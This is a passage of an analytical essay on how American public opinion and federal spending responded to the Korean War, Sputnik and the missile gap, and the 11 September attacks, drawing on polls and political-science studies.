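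Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler's explanation fits this better. In *Success Matters*, an article on the Iraq War, they argued that people will tolerate casualties as long as they expect to win. Gelpi and Feaver had earlier called the public "defeat-phobic, not casualty-phobic". In Korea, support fell just after a defeat and recovered as the army did better. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) tested the idea with rare surveys from the Korean and Vietnam wars that asked about the chances of victory, and found that expectations of victory affected support.

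The evidence for this view is not conclusive. *Casualties and Polls* criticises the three for dividing the Iraq War into artificial phases and measuring casualties separately in each. Gartner and Segura, in *War, casualties, and public opinion*, kept Mueller's emphasis on losses but found that recent casualties also matter, especially when mounting quickly. This could also explain the Korean figures, since the defeats of late 1950 brought very heavy losses, and a few national polls can't separate the effect of the defeats from that of the casualties.

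Congress approved the largest of the supplementary defence requests within weeks of the poll that found 39 per cent support for the war. Voters and politicians could regret sending troops to Korea and still conclude from the war that the country needed a stronger military.

### Would borrowing have made the war more popular?

In *Borrowing Support for War* (2017), Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps ran survey experiments in the United States and Britain that varied how the government would pay for a military operation. People told that the government would raise taxes supported the operation less than people told that it would borrow. Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* puts the fall at around 15 per cent, with similar results across political parties, types of conflict and the two countries. Flores-Macías and Kreps attribute the fall to reluctance to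 bear a direct cost. Debt also has to be repaid, but later and perhaps by someone else.

This suggests that Truman's taxes made the Korean War less popular, though the experiments can't show by how much, because their respondents judged an imaginary conflict in which only the method of payment was in dispute. Americans in 1950 had fresh memories of taxes and inflation from the Second World War, and in the first summer of the Korean War most told Gallup that they would pay more tax for a larger military.

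If taxes reduce support, a government needs a reason to choose them. In *Political Parties at War*, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013) studied American wars from 1789 to 2010 and concluded that the reason was mainly partisan. War taxes can redistribute income for years after the fighting stops, so each party uses them to help its own supporters. Korea fits this explanation, since Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress when the tax acts passed. It fits less well with Kreps's argument in *Taxing Wars*, as summarised in Texas National Security Review's *How Are America's Wars Financed?*, that borrowing has been normal since the Second World War. Borrowing became the rule only later, and most completely after 2001.

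### Did Korea cause the build-up?

The usual view is that NSC 68 would have had little effect without the invasion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* says it had seemed likely to be forgotten, and Acheson later doubted that any large expansion would have happened otherwise. Poole calls the war's decisive effect "incontestable".

The political scientist Benjamin Fordham disagrees. In *Building the Cold War Consensus* (1998), he argues that the administration had begun to turn towards rearmament before June 1950, and that domestic politics determined whether it could go ahead. Its natural supporters were industries and banks with interests abroad. To win over conservatives in Congress who disliked foreign commitments and high spending, it gave up much of its programme of social reform, which included national health insurance, and accepted harsher measures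 against suspected communists at home. On this account, the invasion helped the administration win support for a policy it had already chosen.

Some of Poole's own evidence supports Fordham. In late April 1950 Johnson reportedly told associates that his economy programme was dead and that he and Truman had shaken hands on it. He then asked Congress for another $350 million, but this was less than 3 per cent of the budget, and his 1 June limits for the following year were still below the current year's request. Nitze remembered that most senior officers could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. Without a war, then, the budget might have reached $18 billion, far short of $48 billion. Domestic coalitions also do not easily explain why the force goals fell after MacArthur's victory and rose again after the Chinese attack, since those coalitions did not change between November and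 December.

The invasion and the Chinese attack therefore best explain the size and speed of the build-up. Fordham's account better explains what Americans gave up for it, and why Congress kept paying for a much larger air force after the front in Korea had stopped moving.

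## Sputnik and American spending on science and space, 1957–1969

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had set up a civilian space agency and a new military research agency, and passed a law to pay for science teaching. By 1966 it was spending more than 4 per cent of the federal budget on space. Commentators have since applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to AlphaGo in China and DeepSeek in the United States. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect on American opinion, but surveys from the time suggest a much calmer public. The first increase in military spending was small.

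### What the satellite revealed, and what Eisenhower knew

Sputnik weighed only 184 pounds, but the R-7 rocket that launched it was also an intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviet Union had tested that August. On 3 November the Soviets launched a second satellite, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog. A rocket able to lift that satellite could also fly about 5,000 miles. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon".

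The launches were good evidence that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not that it had an arsenal. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* (2024), a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*, explains that Soviet engineers needed big rockets partly because they had not learned to make light instruments and alloys. Soviet guidance systems also lagged behind American ones, so the Soviets could not be sure of hitting a target.

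President Dwight Eisenhower had reasons to stay calm about Sputnik. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet Union since 1956 and found no preparations to deploy ICBMs. He also knew that the United States could have launched a satellite first. In September 1956 an army rocket had climbed 682 miles, high enough to release one, but the administration had given the satellite project to the navy to keep it from delaying work on missiles. No government protested when Sputnik passed overhead, which made it easier for him to claim that American spy satellites could legally do the same.

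Eisenhower refused to reveal the secret U-2 flights, even when the CIA director suggested it. He told reporters instead that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Then *Aviation Week* disclosed that American radar in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years, which made the president's calm look like complacency or concealment. Wilkinson recounts in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* that the magazine's editor was furious that the government had kept the tracking from the public.

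### The Gaither report and the price of security

Congress was reluctant to spend more on defence before Sputnik. Earlier in 1957 Eisenhower had asked for $39.5 billion and defended the figure on television, but Congress cut it. Defence spending was already about 10 per cent of GDP.

A month after the launch, the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, asked for far more. Eisenhower had appointed it in April 1957 to assess a $40 billion plan for bomb shelters, but it went on to review nuclear strategy as a whole. Paul Nitze, who had led the work on NSC 68, helped write its report. The committee warned that by 1959 American bombers on the ground might be almost defenceless against a Soviet missile attack. It wanted 600 of the first ICBMs instead of 80, and 240 medium-range missiles instead of 60. Its most urgent measures would cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years, and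 a national system of fallout shelters would add more than $20 billion.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records Eisenhower's response on 7 November. He asked what share of national income Americans could "be expected to put up with" giving to defence, and whether the panel wanted to bring back the economic controls he had abolished in 1953. He said a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, added the United States would lose its European allies if it built shelters for Americans alone.

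Eisenhower feared that permanent high spending would produce a "garrison state" and destroy the way of life it was supposed to defend. His economic case was weaker against the urgent measures than against the shelters, because his own budget officials calculated that the country could pay for the urgent measures over five years and still run a surplus. However, a recession then pushed the budget almost $13 billion into deficit in fiscal 1959.

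Eisenhower eventually accepted about $2 billion in extra defence spending. Payne (1994), in *Public opinion and external threats*, found that Eisenhower privately attributed at least two-thirds of one spending supplement to public fears rather than to real security needs.

### Did the public panic?

The social psychologist Donald Michael doubted that the public was so afraid. He argued this in a 1960 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, and had already presented much of the evidence at a seminar recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). Six months before Sputnik's launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. In a Baltimore survey, only about 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what one was, and weeks of heavy news coverage hardly changed that.

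People who knew about Sputnik were mostly unworried. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 per cent thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65 per cent believed that the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days, though it took almost four months. Gallup found that 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance. Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials mistook the volume of news coverage for public feeling.

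*Sputnik and the Race for Space* cites similar results from a survey by the pollster Claude Robinson, in which 40 per cent of Americans had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought. Robinson ran the Opinion Research Corporation, so this is probably the same survey rather than independent confirmation.

Other evidence points to more concern. Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-distance rockets, according to an article in American Heritage. The journalist Samuel Lubell, interviewing people in New Jersey, sensed misgivings behind their apparent indifference. Some of Michael's surveys also date from the first weeks after Sputnik, so they could not capture reactions to the leak of the Gaither report or to the explosion of the navy's Vanguard rocket on its launch pad on 6 December, with the press watching. But people can believe that a rival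 has better rockets without being frightened, and none of these polls found that a majority thought the country was in serious danger.

Sputnik did not rally the public behind Eisenhower, although John Mueller counted it as a rally point. Eisenhower's approval had fallen from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, a period that also included a confrontation over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, and a weakening economy. Robinson concluded that Sputnik had not lowered his approval further.

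Historians still disagree about the panic. Robert Divine praised Eisenhower's restraint but thought he failed a basic test of leadership by not convincing Americans they were safe. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most people never panicked and that politicians and journalists created the crisis, some sincerely and others because they saw the president was vulnerable. Defence companies and scientists also stood to gain from larger budgets. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader and a likely presidential candidate, opened hearings on the missile programme in November.

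The surveys support Mieczkowski. They also fit Zaller's model, since many Americans knew too little about rockets to follow the argument among elites. Yet policymakers acted as though the panic were real. At the meeting on 7 November, Eisenhower told his advisers he had heard that fear "had pervaded the population". If Michael was right, the president then spent a good deal of money to calm a fear that most people did not have.

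### Old plans and new agencies

Much of what the government did in the next year drew on existing plans or institutions. The figures for NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for university research, are for fiscal years.

| Response | Date | Money | What existed before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra defence spending | Winter of 1957–58 | About $2 billion | Annual spending on missiles had grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957 |
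| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), for military research | February 1958 | About $520 million at first | Separate army, navy and air force projects |
| National Defense Education Act | Proposed in January 1958, law on 2 September | About $1 billion over four years | Officials had begun planning a science education bill |
| NASA | Proposed in April 1958, law on 29 July | $145 million in 1959, $5.9 billion in 1966 | An aeronautics research agency founded in 1915 |
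| Growth of the NSF | 1959 budget | From about $50 million to about $135 million | The NSF had existed since 1950 |

The education act is a clear case of Kingdon's policy window. Eisenhower's bills to help build schools had run into trouble in the previous two years, when members of Congress attached desegregation amendments. Before the launch, his officials had therefore begun preparing a bill on science and mathematics teaching instead. After the launch, few members of Congress wanted to vote against catching up with the Soviet Union. The House did replace 10,000 scholarships a year with low-interest student loans, which Eisenhower preferred.

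Debate after Sputnik shaped the decision to create NASA. Eisenhower at first wanted the Pentagon to run all American space activities, and told Republican leaders that he didn't think "we have an enemy on the moon". James Killian, his science adviser since November 1957, persuaded him that a civilian agency would serve research better. Congress was also considering rival bills that could have made the decision for him.

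Accounts of the NSF's growth differ. *"Sputnik-like" Events* (Lehman, 2016) reports that its budget increased by 271 per cent in one year and 964 per cent in eight, but these figures appear to express the later budgets as percentages of the original. The budget would then have grown to about 2.7 times its original size in one year and 9.6 times in eight, increases of roughly 170 and 860 per cent. Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* describes a tripling straight after Sputnik and a twelvefold rise by 1968, which is consistent with these budgets if its count starts a year earlier.

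The growth in spending was enormous for science but small relative to the federal government as a whole. Defence spending had nearly tripled as a share of GDP after the invasion of South Korea, but after Sputnik it stayed at about 10 per cent until 1959 and fell to just over 9 per cent in 1960. Eisenhower imposed no special tax. Taxpayers covered the cost through the general budget, states had to match some of the education grants, and students repaid their loans. The education act's student loans continued under other names until 2017.

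### How the missile gap appeared and disappeared

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, many more ICBMs than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, traces it to a lack of information. In December 1957 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had very high priority and might be a crash effort. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted the boast as fact.

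In August 1959, a panel of outside experts noticed that the Soviets had conducted only 25 missile tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected, and inferred that they were not rushing. But nobody in Washington knew that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of the huge, cumbersome R-7s and wait for a better missile. Because the tests continued, analysts assumed that deployment would follow. The table compares the resulting forecasts, issued in February 1960, with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

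| Forecast or count | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air force's forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

Institutional interests probably affected these numbers. The air force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, gave the highest forecasts, while the army and navy preferred the low end of the agencies' range. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, also chose the high end for the period to mid-1961.

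Politics then made the error hard to correct. In 1959 the defense secretary said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor told Congress that there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could. Democratic senators suspected that the administration had changed its method to get a convenient answer. They questioned the CIA's director for hours, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the danger of falling behind.

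Photographs from American satellites, which began to return film of the Soviet Union in August 1960, settled the question of a missile gap. In February 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that he saw no gap. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) cut the estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The air force still insisted that there were about 50, partly because it thought Moscow's aggressive foreign policy implied a large force. The new estimate also predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the true figure was 91.

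The total cost of the mistake is hard to isolate. By July 1961 Kennedy had added about $6 billion to Eisenhower's last defence budget, but more than half of that was a response to the Berlin crisis. He kept expanding the missile force after the gap had vanished, and the United States eventually had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles. Lehman notes that the American nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967. Sputnik can explain only part of this increase, because the stockpile had already grown about eighteenfold between 1950 and 1957.

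### Apollo and lasting consent

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Six weeks later Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a landing on the Moon before the end of the decade. When Gallup told Americans that this might cost $40 billion, or $225 each, 33 per cent favoured the spending and 58 per cent opposed it. The Apollo programme went ahead anyway and cost about $25 billion.

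Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, collected polls from the following years to test the common belief that Apollo was popular. In these polls, 45 to 60 per cent of Americans consistently thought the government spent too much on space. A majority considered Apollo worth its cost only once, in July 1969, when Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon. The next table compares some of these results with NASA's share of federal spending, which is taken from the government's historical budget tables. The 1967 Harris poll comes from HuffPost, and the 1970 one from the journal The New Atlantis.

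| Year | NASA's share of federal spending | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.9% | 33% would spend $40 billion to reach the Moon, 58% would not |
| 1965 | 4.3% | In summer, 33% wanted to cut the space budget and 16% to raise it; in October, just over half favoured going to the Moon |
| 1966 | 4.4% | – |
| 1967 | 3.5% | 43% supported a Moon landing, 46% opposed it |
| 1969 | 2.3% | Early in the year, 40% wanted cuts and 14% an increase; in July, 53% said Apollo was worth its cost |
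| 1970 | 1.9% | 39% said the landing was worth $4 billion a year for nine years, 56% said it was not |

The fall from 53 to 39 per cent in nine months may reflect fading excitement, but the 1970 question also included the price, and Launius warns that answers about space funding depend heavily on wording. He slightly overstates the opposition when he writes that majorities opposed lunar spending in virtually every poll, since only 46 per cent opposed it in 1967.

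The proportion of Americans who wanted cuts to NASA's spending rose from 33 to 40 per cent between 1965 and early 1969, even though the agency's share of the budget fell by almost half. Thermostatic opinion would normally produce fewer demands for cuts as spending falls, so the amount that people wanted to spend must have fallen faster than the budget did. The Vietnam War and poverty in American cities had become more urgent. In a 1965 Harris poll, 57 per cent said that desalinating water would be a better use of the money.

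Apollo survived because few people felt its cost. Congress cut income taxes in 1964, when NASA's budget was growing fast, so voters saw no tax rise to pay for the Moon programme. The contracts and jobs were concentrated in states such as Texas, Florida, Alabama and California, whose representatives had strong reason to defend them. Olson's logic applies here in the opposite direction from the data-centre disputes, because Apollo's benefits were local and its costs were spread across the country. Congress still began to cut the programme as other demands on the budget grew, three years before anyone reached the Moon.

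The space programme has become more popular with Americans since it became cheap, and NASA now receives well under 1 per cent of federal spending. In an Ipsos poll taken after NASA sent astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in 2026, 62 per cent thought the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs and 34 per cent did not, as Edwards-Levy reports in *Would you go to the moon?*

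### Useful investment or exaggerated danger?

Lehman says the response to Sputnik was expensive but productive. He credits the education act with the greatest increase in scientific and technical expertise in American history, and ARPA with speeding up military and later civilian innovation. He also argues that the Pentagon's decision to accelerate Polaris put missile submarines on patrol in 1960 instead of 1965. The claim about education is hard to test, because the large generation born after the Second World War began to reach university in the mid-1960s and would have produced many more scientists anyway.

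Critics emphasise that the missile gap was a false alarm. An analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank, attributes belief in the gap to existing fears, an exaggerated report and opportunistic candidates, when the United States actually led in ICBMs. At a 1976 congressional hearing, a speaker complained that the country had spent heavily to close gaps that did not exist or did not matter. The error may also have made war more likely. The American build-up left the Soviet Union far behind, and many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up the difference.

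Each reading is right about part of the spending. Better science teaching and more university research were worth having however many missiles the Soviets had. Officials had wanted both before October 1957, and Sputnik helped to get them through Congress. The case for hundreds of extra missiles depended on an estimate of Soviet launchers that turned out to be too high by a factor of at least 35 for mid-1961. Eisenhower had better evidence than his critics about the state of the Soviet programme in 1957, but he kept it secret, so voters could not tell which kind of spending they needed.

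## The attacks of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist terrorist group, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania. Within seven weeks Congress had authorised a war and widened the government's surveillance powers. Eighteen months after the attacks the United States invaded Iraq, which had no part in them. Most Americans supported these decisions at the time, but few fought in the wars, and the government cut taxes during them.

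Neither the government nor the public had been preparing for a long conflict. President George W. Bush had planned to reduce American commitments abroad, as Chorev and Predd (2025) note in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. Defence spending was about 3 per cent of GDP, the lowest share since 1940, although 41 per cent of Americans told Gallup in February 2001 that it was too low. Public willingness to give up civil liberties had already risen and fallen once. In *Negative Liberty* (2007), the political scientist Darren Davis cites a poll taken after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, in which 53 per cent thought the average person would have to give up some liberties to curb terrorism. By 1996, when another pollster asked the same question, the share was only 32 per cent.

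### The largest rally on record

Gallup's Moore reported in *Bush Support Rides Wave of Anti-Terrorism* that Bush's approval rose from 51 per cent just before the attacks to 86 per cent three days after them. This 35-point rise broke the previous record of 18 points, set at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Roosevelt gained 11 points after Pearl Harbor, though he started from a much higher level. Bush's approval reached 90 per cent on 21–22 September, after he called for a war on terrorism in a televised address.

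Bush's approval also stayed high for an unusually long time. According to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002), it remained within five points of its peak for 16 weeks, compared with one to four weeks typically for earlier presidents. It then fell by about six points every three months, to 66 per cent in September 2002. Ipsos' *President Bush's Approval Ratings* (2004) put it at about 50 per cent by 2004, close to where it had started.

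Most of this movement came from people outside his own party. In figures that Davis collected, Democrats' approval of Bush rose from 30 per cent in June 2001 to more than 80 per cent after the attacks, then fell below 20 per cent by September 2004. Republicans' approval stayed above 85 per cent. Zaller's theory would explain the rise by the unity of party leaders and the fall by their later quarrels. Davis adds that some Democrats may have kept quiet about their disapproval for fear of seeming unpatriotic, in which case the polls overstated how many had changed their minds.

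Trust in government rose and fell faster. In March 2001, 30 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. The share reached 65 per cent after the attacks but had fallen to 49 per cent by December. Davis attributes the fall to new limits on civil liberties, but most people in Davis's surveys thought the main law imposing those limits made them safer. Trust may have fallen simply because the shock had begun to wear off.

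### New laws from old proposals

Congress passed four main measures between September 2001 and November 2002.

| Measure | House | Senate | Date | What existed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force against those responsible for the attacks | 420–1 | 98–0 | 14 September 2001 | Nothing specific; officials wrote it in days |
| Patriot Act | 357–66 | 98–1 | Law on 26 October 2001 | Surveillance proposals from the 1990s |
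| Force against Iraq | 296–133 | 77–23 | 10–11 October 2002 | A 1998 law that supported removing Saddam Hussein |
| Department of Homeland Security | 295–132 | 90–9 | Law on 25 November 2002 | A commission's plan and a House bill, both from early 2001 |

The Patriot Act passed quickly because the Justice Department already had drafts of much of what it wanted. After the Oklahoma City bombing, President Bill Clinton had asked for easier use of roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another, and Congress had refused. The 2001 act allowed them in intelligence investigations. The Department of Homeland Security took longer, even though its plan was also ready, because Bush opposed it until June 2002 and then fought Senate Democrats over the rights of its employees. The delay fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, which require political will as well as a proposal.

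In *A Climate of Threat and Vulnerability*, Davis points out that many of the government's new powers came from executive orders and quiet rule changes, not from these votes. In October 2001, for example, Bush secretly let the National Security Agency intercept some international calls and emails without a warrant.

The US government soon used powers created in response to the attacks for other purposes. The Patriot Act let police search a home and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year, investigators made about 11,100 requests for such searches. Most concerned drugs, and 51 concerned terrorism. The authorisation of military force passed in September 2001 covered only those who had carried out or aided the attacks and anyone who sheltered them. Later presidents used it against groups such as al-Shabaab, which emerged in Somalia years afterwards, by classing them as associates of al-Qaeda.

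### Why threat and anxiety had opposite effects

People can expect another attack without feeling afraid. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) measured the two reactions separately in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*. They interviewed 1,549 adults by telephone, about 100 a week, from early October 2001 to early March 2002.

They measured perceived threat by asking how concerned people were about another attack on the country, about a chemical or biological attack, and about harm to themselves, a friend or a relative. They measured anxiety by asking how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened when thinking about the attacks and the American response, and how much the attacks had shaken their sense of safety. Eighty-six per cent were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, but only about 30 per cent had felt scared or frightened "sometimes"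 or more often.

The researchers then tested whether the eight answers reflected one underlying reaction or two. A model with one reaction fitted badly, with an error score of 0.215 on a scale where anything over 0.10 is poor. A model with two reactions, threat and anxiety, scored 0.056 after they let the questions on personal danger and shaken safety count towards both. The correlation between threat and anxiety was 0.57, so the two often went together but were distinct.

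The next table shows how much the probability of holding each view differed between people low and high on each reaction. The estimates are for a politically independent, moderate white man who was average in other respects.

| View | High threat | High anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of Bush | +10 points | −8 points |
| Supports more military action, even with significant American casualties | +21 | −14 |
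| Wants the US to take the leading role in world affairs | +24 | −14 |
| Supports a national identity card | +24 | +9 (not significant) |
| Supports monitoring ordinary people's calls and emails | +16 | +7 (not significant) |
| Supports special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | +23 | +1 (not significant) |

Huddy and colleagues attribute the split to the different effects of perceived threat and anxiety. Perceived threat turns people's attention to the enemy and makes them want to strike back. Anxiety makes people overestimate the danger to themselves and avoid risks, such as a war abroad that might provoke terrorists to attack again. Most Americans did not see surveillance at home as a danger to themselves, since they assumed it would target other people. The researchers had expected anxious people to favour surveillance as a precaution, but found no significant effect. Anxious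 people also knew less about Afghanistan and al-Qaeda, even though they watched slightly more television news.

Many more people felt threatened than anxious, so 72 per cent of the sample supported more military action. Anxiety was highest around New York and among people who knew a victim. The paper therefore suggests that attacks across several regions could reduce support for war by making more people anxious. This is speculative, and the Israelis who heard the most rocket sirens in 2014 were the most supportive of a ground invasion.

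A single survey also can't establish that anxiety caused opposition to war. Someone who disliked the bombing of Afghanistan might have become anxious because of it, and the question about anxiety did mention the American response. The researchers partly addressed this by interviewing the same people again in October 2002 and asking only about their feelings towards terrorists. Anxious people were still more likely to oppose war, this time in Iraq.

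### Anger as a cause

The psychologist Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), a study of 973 Americans. They measured participants' emotions a few weeks after the attacks (Carpenter, *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*, 2003). Two months after the attacks, they asked some participants to write about what made them most angry and others about what made them most afraid, then showed each group news stories and pictures chosen to strengthen that emotion.

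Participants who were made to feel angry thought further attacks less likely and were keener to deport foreigners without valid visas. Those who were made to feel afraid expected more danger, even from causes unrelated to terrorism, and preferred a more conciliatory foreign policy. Lerner had found the same contrast in laboratory work published just before the attacks, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). Anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, so angry people estimated risk much as happy people did.

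Both groups lived in a country where people greatly exaggerated the danger. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that participants put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20 per cent, and the average American's at 48 per cent. If terrorists had killed 3,000 people every year, an American's annual risk of being killed by them would have been about 1 in 95,000. "Directly affected" is vaguer than "killed", but that can't explain a gap that large.

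Later research supports the emphasis on anger more than the claim that fear makes people conciliatory. In *Terrified or Enraged?*, Wayne (2023) gave 5,499 Americans either an invented news report of a terrorist attack or a non-political story. Of those who read about an attack, 62 per cent felt more anger than fear and 18 per cent felt more fear than anger. When Wayne also asked people to write about what frightened or angered them, both emotions raised support for retaliation, though the result for anger was less certain. Only anger significantly increased the wish to punish the attackers as an end in itself.

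Fear may therefore not always push people in the same political direction. *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, a book covering terrorism, disease, immigration and climate change, finds that anxious people support policies that promise protection. A frightened person might support a quick reprisal as protection but oppose a long war as another danger.

Anger also no longer unites Americans as it did in 2001. In Wayne's experiment, Republicans were angrier about attacks by jihadists, and Democrats about attacks by white nationalists. Their disagreement over retaliation shrank by about half when Wayne prompted both groups to feel angry.

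### Which liberties people would trade

A survey by National Public Radio, Harvard and the Kaiser Family Foundation found that the vast majority of Americans would give up some civil liberties to fight terrorism. People were more selective when asked about particular rights. Between November 2001 and January 2002, Davis and Brian Silver asked roughly 1,450 adults to choose between a liberty and security on a series of issues. Davis repeated the questions in 2004 with a new sample of 954. The table shows the share who chose the liberty.

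| Issue | 2001–02 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties in general | 55% | 42% |
| No racial profiling | 82% | 85% |
| No searches without a warrant | 75% | 74% |
| No monitoring of calls and emails | 65% | 61% |
| No indefinite detention of non-citizen suspects | 51% | 62% |
| No national identity cards | 46% | 41% |
| Teachers may criticise anti-terrorism policy | 38% | 48% |
| Membership of a terrorist organisation is not in itself a crime | 28% | 27% |

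Davis concludes that support for civil liberties recovered after 2001, but the results in the table are more mixed. People became more tolerant of dissent and less willing to detain suspects without charge, but slightly less protective of privacy.

Some of these views were also easy to change. When interviewers asked supporters of indefinite detention to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a long time, 42 per cent moved towards civil liberties. When they asked opponents to suppose that detention would prevent crimes, 43 per cent moved towards supporting it. Views on racial profiling were much firmer, as only 14 per cent of its opponents moved towards accepting it.

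Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that people who felt more threatened were less protective of their liberties, but that those who distrusted the government were reluctant to trade liberties for security whatever the threat. In a book, Davis estimates that people with no worry about another attack and no trust in government chose civil liberties over security about 70 per cent of the time, compared with just under 50 per cent for the most worried and trusting. Threat and trust each had a clear effect, but the book's regression does not confirm that either changed the other's effect. African Americans chose civil liberties about 10 percentage points more often than white Americans, perhaps because many saw the government itself as a possible threat.

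### Who paid

Immigrants lost liberty most directly. In the weeks after the attacks, the government held 762 foreigners, some for months, on immigration charges while the FBI investigated them. It later made men from 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities, register with the authorities. More than 80,000 did so and over 13,000 faced deportation, but the programme led to no known terrorism convictions.

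A small volunteer force did the fighting. Only about 0.5 per cent of Americans were on active duty at any given time in the following decade, and Congress never seriously considered a draft. About 7,000 American service members died in the wars after 2001. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that violence in Iraq killed around 200,000 civilians.

At first, taxpayers felt almost none of the cost of the wars that followed the attacks. Annual defence spending rose from about $305 billion in fiscal 2001 to $690 billion in 2010, when it was 4.7 per cent of GDP. Congress cut taxes in June 2001, before the attacks, and again in May 2003, two months after the invasion of Iraq. The federal budget went from a surplus of $128 billion in fiscal 2001 to a deficit of $413 billion in 2004, partly because of a recession. In 2021 the Costs of War project estimated the total cost of the wars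 at about $8 trillion, including the future care of veterans. Because the government borrowed, voters avoided the direct cost that Flores-Macías and Kreps found reduces support for war.

Even so, demand for more defence spending soon fell. In February 2002, 33 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the country spent too little on defence, down from 41 per cent a year earlier. Bush had just proposed the largest increase in two decades, and few people can have felt safer than before the attacks, so the fall looks like thermostatic opinion.

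### What lasted

The new measures lasted longer than the public mood that led to them. In October 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that the security measures would become "a permanent part of the way we live". Congress had set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in March 2006 it made 14 permanent. The Department of Homeland Security still exists. Congress did not repeal the authorisation for the Iraq war until December 2025, 14 years after most American troops had left Iraq.

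Proposals that asked ordinary people to inform on one another, or openly collected data on everyone, did less well. beSpacific's *New Survey Indicates Americans Remain Fearful of Terrorism* lists two that the government had dropped. Operation TIPS would have had workers such as meter readers report suspicious behaviour, and Total Information Awareness was a Pentagon plan to search huge collections of personal records. The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records ran in secret for years, but Congress ended it in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it.

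Public willingness to give up liberties fell, then rose again after new attacks. According to Pew figures cited by Gizmodo, the share who thought it necessary fell from 43 to 27 per cent in the two years to 2009. Soon after a failed attempt to blow up an airliner that December, Boulder Weekly's *Most Americans would curb liberties to be safer* reported a poll in which 51 per cent thought so. The two questions differed, so the attempt may explain only part of the gap. In AP-NORC Center polls, which offer a better comparison, support for reading foreigners' emails without a warrant fell from 47 per cent in 2011 to 27 per cent in 2021.

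### Did the public demand the Iraq war?

Defenders of the Iraq war can point to polls in which the public seemed readier for war than its leaders. Two days after the attacks, 78 per cent of Americans thought it likely that Saddam Hussein was personally involved. In November 2001, 74 per cent told Gallup they favoured sending troops to remove him, up from 52 per cent that February.

But supporting an invasion is not the same as demanding one, and after the attacks officials turned to Iraq before any pollster asked about it. On the afternoon of 11 September, according to an aide's notes, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted to know whether there was enough evidence to strike Saddam as well as al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. Rumsfeld had signed a public letter in 1998 calling for Saddam's removal. By August 2002 public support for an invasion had slipped to 53 per cent, almost exactly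 where it had been before the attacks. In September fewer than 40 per cent supported invading if the United Nations was opposed. Voters would have put little pressure on a president who wanted to wait.

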